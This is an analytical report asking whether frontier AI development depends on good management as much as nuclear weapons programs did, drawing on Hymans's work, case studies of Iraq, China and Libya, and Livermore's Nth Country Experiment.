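# Does frontier AI demand the organizational capacity that nuclear weapons did?

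## What is being compared?

Organizational capacity is the ability to get many specialists, suppliers and machines to produce one working result. An organization can have plenty of money, good staff and information and still have very little of it. One part of organizational capacity is management quality, meaning how well leaders set goals, leave experts to do their work, hear bad news and correct mistakes.

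The idea of organizational capacity matters in the study of nuclear proliferation because several states that wanted a nuclear weapon, and could pay for the attempt, never got one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes this mainly to bad management. He told Keck (2012), in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, that such management is typical of states run through personal loyalty to a ruler. The question now is whether bad management hinders the building of frontier models as severely as it hindered the building of nuclear weapons. Frontier models are the AI models among the most capable at a given date.

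Suppose two organizations have the same money, materials and access to published work, but one has much worse managers. In Hymans's account of the bomb, the badly run one finishes many years late or not at all. If in AI it finishes only a few months late, with a somewhat weaker model, then AI is less sensitive to management than the bomb was, and badly run states and firms can obtain capabilities that bad management once denied them.

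Hymans told Keck that the world had been fortunate, since the states that sought the bomb in recent decades were among the least able to build it. Reviewing Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Michael Chase concluded that slow programs give other governments years to try diplomacy. AI may offer no such delay. Overestimating a badly run rival also does harm. Hymans argued that Washington repeatedly overrated North Korea's nuclear progress and gave the regime economic help as a result.

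### The two production chains

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), a design, fabrication and, normally, a test. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, divided this work among three main sites. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes an industrial complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that pursued three uranium enrichment technologies in parallel, and another at Hanford, Washington, that produced plutonium. Both materials went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, where, according to the K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project*, staff built three weapons and tested one on July 16, 1945.

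The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress in 1993, ranks obtaining the nuclear material as the greatest single obstacle for most countries. It estimates that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret program could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail. The remaining steps require many kinds of expertise, as well as systems integration, which means making parts from different specialists work together. A nuclear test is useful but not strictly necessary. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the United States never tested a uranium weapon before it used one.

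The chain for a frontier model starts with chips and the electricity to run them. "Compute" usually means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, a finite physical input that the product can't be made without.

The product is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. When training stops, the developer owns a very large file of weights. Anyone with that file, some code and enough chips can run the model.

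The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material, which can take a lot of labour.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning that nobody programmed into it. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

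Post-training makes the base model useful for tasks. Developers train it further on chosen examples, which is one form of fine-tuning, and apply reinforcement learning, in which they use a score to reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. This stage needs less compute than pretraining but a great deal of labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the amount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more compute in initial training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

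Deployment makes the model available for use. Developers combine it with other software, such as filters, web search and a chat interface. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system built around it. Developers may keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, or they may publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. After release, they watch how the system performs and update it.

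| | Nuclear weapon | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, and power to run them |
| Largest industrial task | Producing the fissile material | Building or renting the computing sites and running pretraining |
| Making the result usable | Design and fabrication | Post-training and integration with other software |
| Finding out whether it works | A test, or confidence without one | Repeated tests during and after training |
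| Making a second one | More fissile material, more fabrication | Copying a file |

The most important difference between the two chains is how easily an organization can join partway through. Different developers can carry out different stages of AI development, so an organization can download someone else's weights and start at post-training. A bomb program could in theory skip the early stages by buying fissile material, but the Office of Technology Assessment found such material extremely difficult to obtain from the countries that had it.

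### Four things that "capacity" runs together

Dennis lists what a nation needs to build a bomb besides the will to do so: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, sites, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. People often call all of these "capacity", but this report needs to separate money, materials, written knowledge and the ability to organize people, because a country or firm can have three of these and lack the fourth.

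Money is the easiest to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But spending is a poor guide to results. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear program, which the Office of Technology Assessment put at 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal one. Like the Manhattan Project, it pursued several enrichment technologies at once, but it never built a bomb. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's treatment of his scientists. The 1991 Gulf War also interrupted the work, so the contrast with the Manhattan Project alone doesn't establish that this treatment caused the failure.

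Materials are fissile material for nuclear weapons and chips for AI. Written knowledge covers physics papers, blueprints and patents for nuclear weapons, and research papers, published code and the training recipe for AI. The training recipe is the data, settings, code and order of steps that produce a given model.

Much of what a working engineer knows is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and personal contact and find hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example from Iran. Engineers there had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of their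 machines destroyed themselves. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the rotors. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

So a lack of tacit knowledge delays a program more often than it stops one, which is also Dennis's judgement. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. He recalls that PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had one technician with the right touch. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and a laboratory then needed only training on the machine. How far the hard-won skills of AI training have similarly been built into shared software is an empirical question.

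An organization that has money, materials, documents and scientists still needs the ability to organize people. Passing on tacit knowledge also depends on this ability, because skilled people share what they know only if they stay, talk to one another and can admit that something has failed. Dennis credits part of the Manhattan Project's success to the choice of General Leslie Groves, who had just managed the building of the Pentagon and knew how to assemble staff and materials across a continent.

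### Using, catching up, advancing

How much of this capacity an organization needs depends on its goal. Some organizations only want to use an existing capability. Others want to catch up by building a model that matches what another developer has already shown to be possible. A few want to advance the frontier by building what nobody has built.

Using an existing model takes the least organizational capacity. A government office needs either a subscription or the chips to run an open-weight model on its own machines. It also needs some competent staff, but they don't have to know how to pretrain a model. There was no comparable option for nuclear weapons, because the states that had warheads did not sell them.

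Developers that are catching up face less uncertainty because they know the goal can be reached. Before 1945 nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, set up three successive scientific committees to study the problem, and sought President Roosevelt's approval only after the third had stated that a weapon was feasible within a reasonable time. As Dennis observes, later programs did not face that doubt. An AI developer that is catching up knows that the model it is trying to match exists, and may also be able to query it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this method can spread advanced capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to learn from.

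Commentators often compare the leading AI companies with the Manhattan Project, which is reasonable because both are examples of organizations at the frontier. But the failed nuclear programs on which Hymans's argument rests were all trying to catch up, so they should be compared with second-rank AI developers trying to match an existing model. If such developers succeed despite poor management, that is evidence against a close parallel with the bomb, but not evidence that a badly run organization could lead the field.

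### Where the analogy strains

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She sorted them into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of the four is about how well run an organization must be to build either technology. Writers in this literature justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the civil and military uses of both technologies and their strategic importance. The differences they list include that AI is software, that it is progressing quickly and that private companies play a leading role.

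Hatz argues that the comparison is still worthwhile despite such differences, because finding out that a nuclear lesson fails for AI is informative. That defence works well here, where the question is whether a difference exists. Still, some of the differences directly affect the consequences of bad management.

One difference is that the bomb has a threshold. The lethality of a chemical or biological weapon grows roughly with the amount of agent, but a nuclear weapon, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains, gives no yield unless several physical conditions are met together. A program that does most of the work well may still fail to produce a working weapon. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that opposes the analogy, makes a similar point about strategy: a state either has the bomb or does not, and even an old,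 crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI varies with its performance. A poorly run AI developer may therefore end up with a mediocre model that is still worth using.

The contrast is not quite so sharp, because bomb programs also differ by degree. Hymans told Keck in 2012 that North Korea, after at least 30 years of trying, had demonstrated only a bare minimum of explosive capacity and no operational arsenal. AI might also have something like a threshold, since the AI Frontiers commentary allows that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage.

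The moving frontier, by contrast, makes AI more demanding for an organization. A state that has built a bomb must pay to maintain it, but the bomb still works after a rival builds a better one. One peculiarity of AI, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that its advantages do not plateau. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to repeat the achievement with new data, new methods and usually more chips, and each round gives bad management another chance to do damage. Pakistan and North Korea took a very long time to build a bomb and could then remain nuclear powers, but an AI developer that takes as long will find that the frontier has moved.

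Nuclear technology and AI models also differ in how easily they can be copied and spread. Klyman and Piliero write that the movement of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders is fairly easy to notice, while very little can stop the spread of a model once its developer has released it openly. Hatz reports the same point from the literature on controlling compute, which finds no direct nuclear parallel to released weights. Weights fit the definition of explicit knowledge that Carrigan takes from MacKenzie and Spinardi, because people can store and copy them by impersonal means. But producing them depended on skills nobody wrote down, and whoever downloads them gets the capability without those skills. The recipient can use the model and gets real help in catching up, but still does not know how to build the next one.

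Nuclear weapons and AI also have different builders. States ran the nuclear weapons programs, and Hymans's theory is about states. In 2023, by Klyman and Piliero's figures, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A firm may be much better run than its home state, at least while the ruler leaves it alone, and a badly run state may buy AI from a well-run firm abroad.

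## Did management decide which nuclear weapons programs succeeded?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans starts from the observation that later nuclear weapons programs were slower than early ones. He counts 17 states that decided to build a nuclear weapon, as opposed to keeping the option open. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. If building a bomb were mainly a technical problem, the later programs should have been faster, because by then much of the science was public and some of the equipment was for sale.

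| | Got a bomb (years taken) | Gave up (years spent) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began before 1970 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), Israel (15), India (10) | None | None |
| Began in 1970 or later | Pakistan (18), South Africa (5), North Korea (29) | Libya (33), South Korea (8), Yugoslavia (13), Brazil (12), Iraq (9), Syria (6) | Iran (26 by 2011) |

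The figures measure the years from the decision to pursue a bomb to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapons if the state did not test. South Africa was quicker than France, so only Pakistan and North Korea account for the slowdown among the successful programs. North Korea's figure is 29 years because Hymans judges its 2006 test a failure and counts to the minimally successful one in 2009.

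The fall in the success rate is better supported, but it depends on which states are on the list. Hymans leaves out those that he thinks only explored the idea, including Nazi Germany and Sweden. If Nazi Germany were counted as a serious attempt, the early success rate would no longer be perfect. He concedes that all such lists are quite unreliable, but says that the others in use show the same trends. States can also give up for reasons other than bad management. Syria, for example, apparently suffered a major setback when Israel bombed its secret reactor site in 2007.

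Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, finds several other explanations for the slowdown inadequate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections and export controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Lack of money does not explain it either, because China succeeded during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Nor does lack of experience, since most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they started, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were entering a new field. Wavering political support did not stop France, which tested a bomb within six years of deciding to build one, although several of its prime ministers tried to shelve the decision.

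### From weak institutions to slow work

In his own explanation, Hymans borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and professional offices limit a ruler's interference. A leader there may want to overrule the engineers, but doing so has drawbacks and goes against custom. In a neopatrimonial state, the ruler governs through personal loyalty, and institutions do little to check him. Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that officials in such a state practically expect him to interfere.

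Hymans argues that interference does so much damage because nuclear work needs many specialists to be both enthusiastic and meticulous, which a ruler cannot achieve by giving orders. A program runs well when its managers provide ample resources, let the specialists control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Rulers who rely on greed and fear may provide the resources, but they lose the specialists' commitment and the benefits of letting them control their work. Staff learn to avoid notice and to blame one another. Politics starts to decide technical questions, and the work slows down or goes in the wrong direction. A ruler who badly wants the bomb interferes more, which makes these problems worse.

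Hymans argues that scientists who control their own work get results, and that weak state institutions usually lead to bad management. A well-run program that succeeded in a state with weak institutions would support the first claim and count against the second. The first claim matters more for AI, because most of the organizations building it are firms.

### Iraq under Jafar and Kamel

Before 1981, Saddam Hussein had damaged Iraq's nuclear program by dismissing and jailing scientists and officials. He was holding its leading scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. In June 1981 Israel bombed the half-built Osiraq reactor, and Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. According to Hymans, the attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while they made good progress.

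Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, then took over. According to Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, this happened in May 1987, and Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic uranium enrichment in favour of gas centrifuges. Kamel also made scientists compete with one another and repeat work that others had finished. That year he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run.

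By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had worked on nuclear weapons for ten years and still had no weapons-grade uranium. Hymans puts the program's cost at $1 billion, far below the Office of Technology Assessment's figure.

The Obeidi episode is good evidence that fear can ruin technical work, because it connects a false estimate and an absurd deadline to a specific broken part. But it happened late in the program, and Gaurav Kampani, reviewing Hymans's book in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, argues that Kamel arrived too late to explain the failure. He says Hymans's own evidence shows that Saddam left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress.

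Kampani puts part of the blame on Jafar, who insisted on his own variant of the enrichment equipment over a proven one and restricted contact between his teams. He also points to Iraq's shortage of technical staff and weak industry. He asks why, if Iraq's institutions were so hostile to science, it succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

Hymans replied that Saddam had always been able to coerce his scientists, but that political control became suffocating only under Kamel. He welcomed the idea of comparing different technologies, but did not address Iraqi industry. Kampani's point about Jafar fits the claim about management quite well, since hoarding information is bad management whoever does it. But it also shows that a scientist free from political control can still run a program badly.

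Missiles and chemical weapons are harder for Hymans to explain. If the same ruler and institutions failed at the bomb but succeeded at other weapons, then either something besides management held back the bomb, or bad management hinders some technologies less than others. AI could be one of the technologies it hinders less.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, offers another account of the same years in her book *Unclear Physics* (2016). She drew on archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and decision-makers from Iraq and Libya, according to a Wilson Center notice of a seminar on the book. She agrees with Hymans that personal rule weakened both states. But in her summary for War on the Rocks, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that it mainly left the states unable to plan, carry out or review a complicated project,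 and the rulers unaware of how it was going. Most of the time, the scientists managed the work without the rulers' interference.

Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what his scientists chose to tell him. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, which Kamel ran. Saddam responded by giving Kamel the nuclear program.

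Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about how Kamel affected the program. He was brutal to his employees in her account too, although he never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays. But she thinks the program was beginning to make progress after its reorganization, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. She concludes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

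Hymans thinks the project had already failed. He notes that during the war the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields, which suggests Saddam no longer valued them much. He also objects to imagining the 1990s without the invasion, because the invasion came from Saddam's own political needs and personality.

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would have needed about 13 years to finish, longer than any of the early programs except Israel's. In that case, bad management caused a long delay, but the program failed because a war stopped it.

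### China under Nie Rongzhen

China in the 1950s and 1960s was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its original target. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, liked to say "As a manager, I am a servant," and he valued expertise over political reliability, which was unusual in Maoist China.

Nie needed political protection to work this way. Hymans told Keck that the Chinese Communist Party was a real institution that could sometimes restrain Mao Zedong, while in Iraq Saddam was the state. In his reply to the reviewers, Hymans describes a contest between Mao's faction and one around President Liu Shaoqi that favoured orderly administration. The nuclear program advanced quickly when Liu's faction was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was.

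Mao won that contest in the Cultural Revolution, which he launched in 1966. Politics took precedence over science, and China's nuclear submarine project suffered badly as its experts left to do farm work. Hymans estimates that China needed about a decade after Mao's death to start making significant technical progress again.

These changes within China are more informative than comparing China with Iraq, because the country, the ruler and much of the workforce stayed the same while the scientists' protection varied. But the Cultural Revolution disrupted far more than laboratory management, so it does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

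Kampani, by contrast, argues that interference from the top can't decide the outcome, because politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Saddam's, and yet Mao's succeeded. He thinks the important difference was the Chinese program's much stronger scientific professionalism. He adds that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two decades to complete, even though Mao's successors had stronger institutions and easier access to foreign technology.

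Hymans accepted much of this. He wrote that institutions are "not destiny" and that an exceptional manager such as Nie can offset them. When Kampani concluded that neopatrimonial rule was necessary for failure but not sufficient, Hymans called it a nice summary of what he had been trying to prove. This position is more modest than the contrast between two kinds of state suggests, because it allows a badly governed state to succeed if it can protect one good organization.

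Hymans also thinks that if Nie had been merely competent, China would not have had the bomb before the Cultural Revolution, and probably not by the end of it either. If Hymans is right, management decided the outcome in China, but the outcome depended on one general's talent and a margin of about two years, neither of which anyone could have predicted from the type of state.

### Does the type of state predict success?

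Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, finds the claim about management persuasive but the claim about states less so. He regards the Soviet Union as neopatrimonial, but it built a bomb in four years, faster than any country except the United States. Its leaders respected the nuclear program's autonomy, as the claim about management requires, but according to the claim about states, weak institutions should have made that unlikely. The United States also fits the claim about states poorly, because it built a bomb faster than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel but scores below all four on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough measure of institutions.

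Hymans classifies the Soviet Union differently. In *Botching the Bomb*, he follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in treating Soviet communism as a variant of the western European bureaucratic state, bad at many things but good at large scientific projects. He and Fuhrmann also disagree about India. India scores about the same as Yugoslavia on the index, but Hymans considers it a legal-rational state because it inherited a strong civil service from British rule.

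In his reply, Hymans stressed that states lie along a spectrum and said he put little weight on the index because it was so crude. He preferred to weigh many qualitative signs and the opinions of country specialists. This approach is probably more accurate for any one country, but whoever classifies a state already knows whether it got the bomb, and that knowledge could bias the classification.

Fuhrmann lists ten states from Hymans's data with low scores: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. Excluding Iran, four of the nine got a bomb, compared with six of the seven remaining states in the data. The four took 16.5 years on average and the six took 6.5. If the Soviet Union moves to the low group, as Fuhrmann's description of it implies, the counts become five of ten and five of six. If India leaves the low group instead, as Hymans would prefer,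 they become three of eight and seven of eight. States with weaker institutions got a bomb less often in all three versions, but moving a single country changes the size of the gap considerably.

Hymans also corrected a statistical error in the book. He wrote that the correlation between government capacity and the efficiency of nuclear projects was −0.57, not the 0.77 he had printed, and that it was still strongly significant. With the corrected figure, differences in the index account for about a third of the variation in efficiency between projects, rather than nearly 60 percent.

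Much of the rest may come from causes that Fuhrmann thinks Hymans dismissed too soon. He finds it hard to explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without considering that the United States was fighting the largest war in history. Brazil, by contrast, had less strategic need for a bomb as its security improved, which may have slowed its program. Fuhrmann concludes that the case studies show that management matters, but not how much it matters relative to other causes.

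Hymans agreed that the field should try to measure this, but said the rival theories were still too undeveloped to test against his own. He answered that he had largely controlled for leaders' determination by studying only states that had committed to building a bomb. He acknowledged that commitment still varied among them. Mao's enthusiasm, for example, both helped and harmed the Chinese program.

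### Buying what the program lacks

A ruler whose own organization is weak might try to buy the technology instead, as Libya did on a large scale. It bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant and blueprints for a weapon from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. After Muammar Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans takes this as support for his view that foreign help greatly benefits well-managed programs but does much less for badly managed ones, and may even harm them.

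Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that Libya's failure had more to do with a weak state than with a meddling ruler. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and the country trained too few scientists and engineers. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor because nobody could filter the water. Even good managers would have struggled, at least until they had trained people and repaired basic services.

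Argentina trusted the wrong expert. President Juan Perón gave his nuclear program to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had misread his experiment. Argentina's physicists could have checked his work, but Perón lost their support by backing Richter so completely.

Kampani argues that political leaders everywhere lack the knowledge to judge their experts, so they depend on institutions to vet technical claims, and secret programs usually go without that vetting. He therefore thinks the episode has little to do with neopatrimonial rule as such.

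Yugoslavia had the opposite difficulty, because its scientists were skilled enough to find jobs abroad. Many had trained in Western laboratories, and thousands of scientists and other technical staff later left. When President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the state no longer had the people to build one.

Fuhrmann doubts that foreign help held back many programs in this way, and points out that India clearly gained from it. Hymans replies that he never denied that well-run programs could gain from foreign help, and cites a statistical study by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery that supports his argument.

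### How much rests on a few cases

The evidence is strongest that nuclear weapons programs needed honest reporting. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how much Saddam interfered, what Kamel achieved and how close Iraq came to a bomb, but in both accounts people hid bad news from their superiors and the program suffered for it. There is also good evidence, from Argentina as well as Iraq, that programs needed somebody who could judge technical claims.

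The evidence that professional autonomy helped is also fairly strong. The American, Soviet and Chinese programs all gave their scientists a good deal of autonomy, and all three finished quickly. Jafar's record suggests, however, that autonomy works only alongside competent leadership within the program. Whether a ruler's meddling usually caused failure is much less certain, because the two main accounts of Iraq contradict each other on that point.

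Detailed evidence on this question comes from only a few cases. Hymans's book has four full case studies, but he concluded that one of them, Argentina, never had a weapons project, so it is not among his 17 programs. Another, Yugoslavia, hardly got started. His detailed studies of large programs are therefore Iraq and China. Braut-Hegghammer's research adds Libya, and there are shorter accounts of the other programs.

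Hymans claims that neopatrimonial states usually take much longer to build a bomb and fail more often, not that they cannot build one. Pakistan and North Korea both did. Among the states that succeeded, those with weaker institutions took about ten years longer on average. This difference gives a rough yardstick for AI, but it probably overstates the effect of management because it also includes any delay caused by weak industry, export controls and hesitant leaders.

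## Was published design knowledge ever what held bomb programs back?

Hymans's figures show that the success rate of bomb programs fell while the published literature grew. This counts against the idea that states failed because they did not know how to design a bomb, though much else changed in those decades. The Livermore laboratory in California ran a more direct test from 1964 to 1967, before any of the failed programs on Hymans's list had begun. It had a few young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from published work alone.

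Livermore, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, called this the Nth Country Experiment. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, American analysts in the 1950s talked of a "4th country" problem, the question of who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to worry about an unknown number of others. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

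### Three physicists and a library

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the experiment's operating rules. The experiment was meant to test whether "a few well trained people without contact with classified information" could design a credible nuclear weapon with a modest effort. The explosion had to be large enough to matter militarily, so that a small nation with a handful of such weapons would have more influence in its foreign relations.

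David Dobson and David Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had earned physics doctorates in 1964, in areas that had little to do with weapons. At his interview, Selden tried hard to bring up everything he knew about nuclear physics, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew. He understood why when he later learned about the experiment.

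The physicists could use any unclassified material they could find. They still needed security clearances, because American law treats a weapon design as secret even if its designers worked it out from library books. The committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, to avoid giving hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). It also volunteered nothing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated the correspondence, compared it to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

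Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took more than two and a half. The total effort was still only about three person-years, much of it spent writing reports. At first the physicists worked separately and duplicated some of each other's work, and they put in the most effort when the committee wanted to see their notebooks. They kept underestimating how long they needed. Dobson and Selden later said they would have submitted an earlier, less developed design if they had known how long the final one would take.

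They submitted that design in December 1966. The following April the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test, and the committee held a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

### How good was the design?

Livermore judged the experiment a success. Frank told officials this in the briefing that Dobson and colleagues published, adding that it was one of the few facts about the experiment that were not secret. A 1967 State Department notice called the design workable. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the pair that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

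In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubted the design, pointing out that only the young physicists who produced it vouch for it in the heavily censored summary report. The two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, used computer programs that the designers did not have, and their results disagreed with some of the designers' figures. Eby and Germain thought confidence in the predicted yield, the energy of the explosion, was unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the weapon would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it worked at all.

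Records published by the National Security Archive in 2025 answer part of this objection. They show that Livermore presented the experiment as a success to other parts of the government, so the favourable verdict did not come from the designers alone. But censors removed the test results, and Dobson's recollection of the explosion's size is vague. The records therefore support the fairly modest finding that newcomers using public sources produced a design that experienced weapons designers took seriously, though the newcomers could not reliably predict how well it would perform.

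### What the exercise left out

Frank described two major technical problems for a country that wants a small nuclear arsenal: producing the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. It also excluded engineering and fabrication, because its rules required the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape. The experiment therefore did not test the capacity to produce a weapon, which includes the plants, the skilled workers and the managers who coordinate their work.

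The rules also gave the physicists help that a new program would have had to organize for itself. The physicists could ask for calculations on Livermore's computers, and senior laboratory staff stood in for the support groups that would carry out experiments in a real country. These staff could use only information and techniques from the open literature, but the physicists did not have to recruit them, pay them or settle their disputes.

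The physicists were also unusually well qualified. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected strictly, especially for research posts like these, and Frank put all three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates.

In other respects the exercise was harder than real design work. Frank noted that the physicists could not explain and defend their ideas before a larger group of equally talented colleagues. Dobson and Selden added that they delayed some requests to the committee, and never made others, for fear of looking foolish. In a real program the physicists would also have learned from building the weapon and could have changed the design along the way.

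A real program might not have let them choose which type of weapon to design. Of the two known types, they chose the harder one, partly because it was the more interesting problem, though they acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a scientist would naturally choose this way, but that a government might care more about quick results. In a real program, a manager would have had to make that choice without driving away the scientists who preferred the harder problem.

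The summary report also estimates the money and staff needed for the work the exercise left out. Plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million, then roughly $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The complex for making the weapons would need about 400 more staff, who would put in over 130 times as much labour in one year as the physicists did in the entire experiment.

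These figures were deliberately low. The estimate for the weapons complex assumed an existing military site with the cheapest workable buildings, and the plutonium figure drew partly on published prices of power reactors. The figures also assumed that the plants would work once paid for, which Iraq's experience shows is far from certain.

### What the builders had to learn

Livermore studied how far outsiders could get with published work. In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi examined the unpublished knowledge of insiders, drawing on the history of the bomb's development and spread and on their interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore.

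The founders of Los Alamos expected a small job. According to the version of the article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the laboratory, because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory that autumn provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

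Los Alamos grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium there, and partly because most of the practical tasks proved much harder than the physicists had expected. Metals, explosives and electronics each needed their own research. In the spring of 1944, measurements showed that one of the planned weapons would not work with plutonium from the production reactors. By July the laboratory had abandoned it for an alternative that it understood much less well. Oppenheimer considered resigning, but others persuaded him to stay. The laboratory had started out much like a large university physics department, and it became an organization of specialist groups with narrow tasks. It could change course within months because its scientists reported the bad news and its leaders acted on it. That did not happen in Iraq when the scientists there saw that they would miss their deadline.

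Oppenheimer's estimate may have been reasonable for the problem he was describing. The three Livermore physicists, about the number of people he had in mind, worked out a design on paper. They acknowledged that they had advantages over his staff, since they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics. But his estimate was no guide to how large an organization was needed to produce a weapon.

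The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought experience still mattered half a century later. They relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The programs only approximate the physics, so designers check and adjust them against past nuclear tests. Even then, a prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield counted as pretty good. According to Dennis, the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and had only 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

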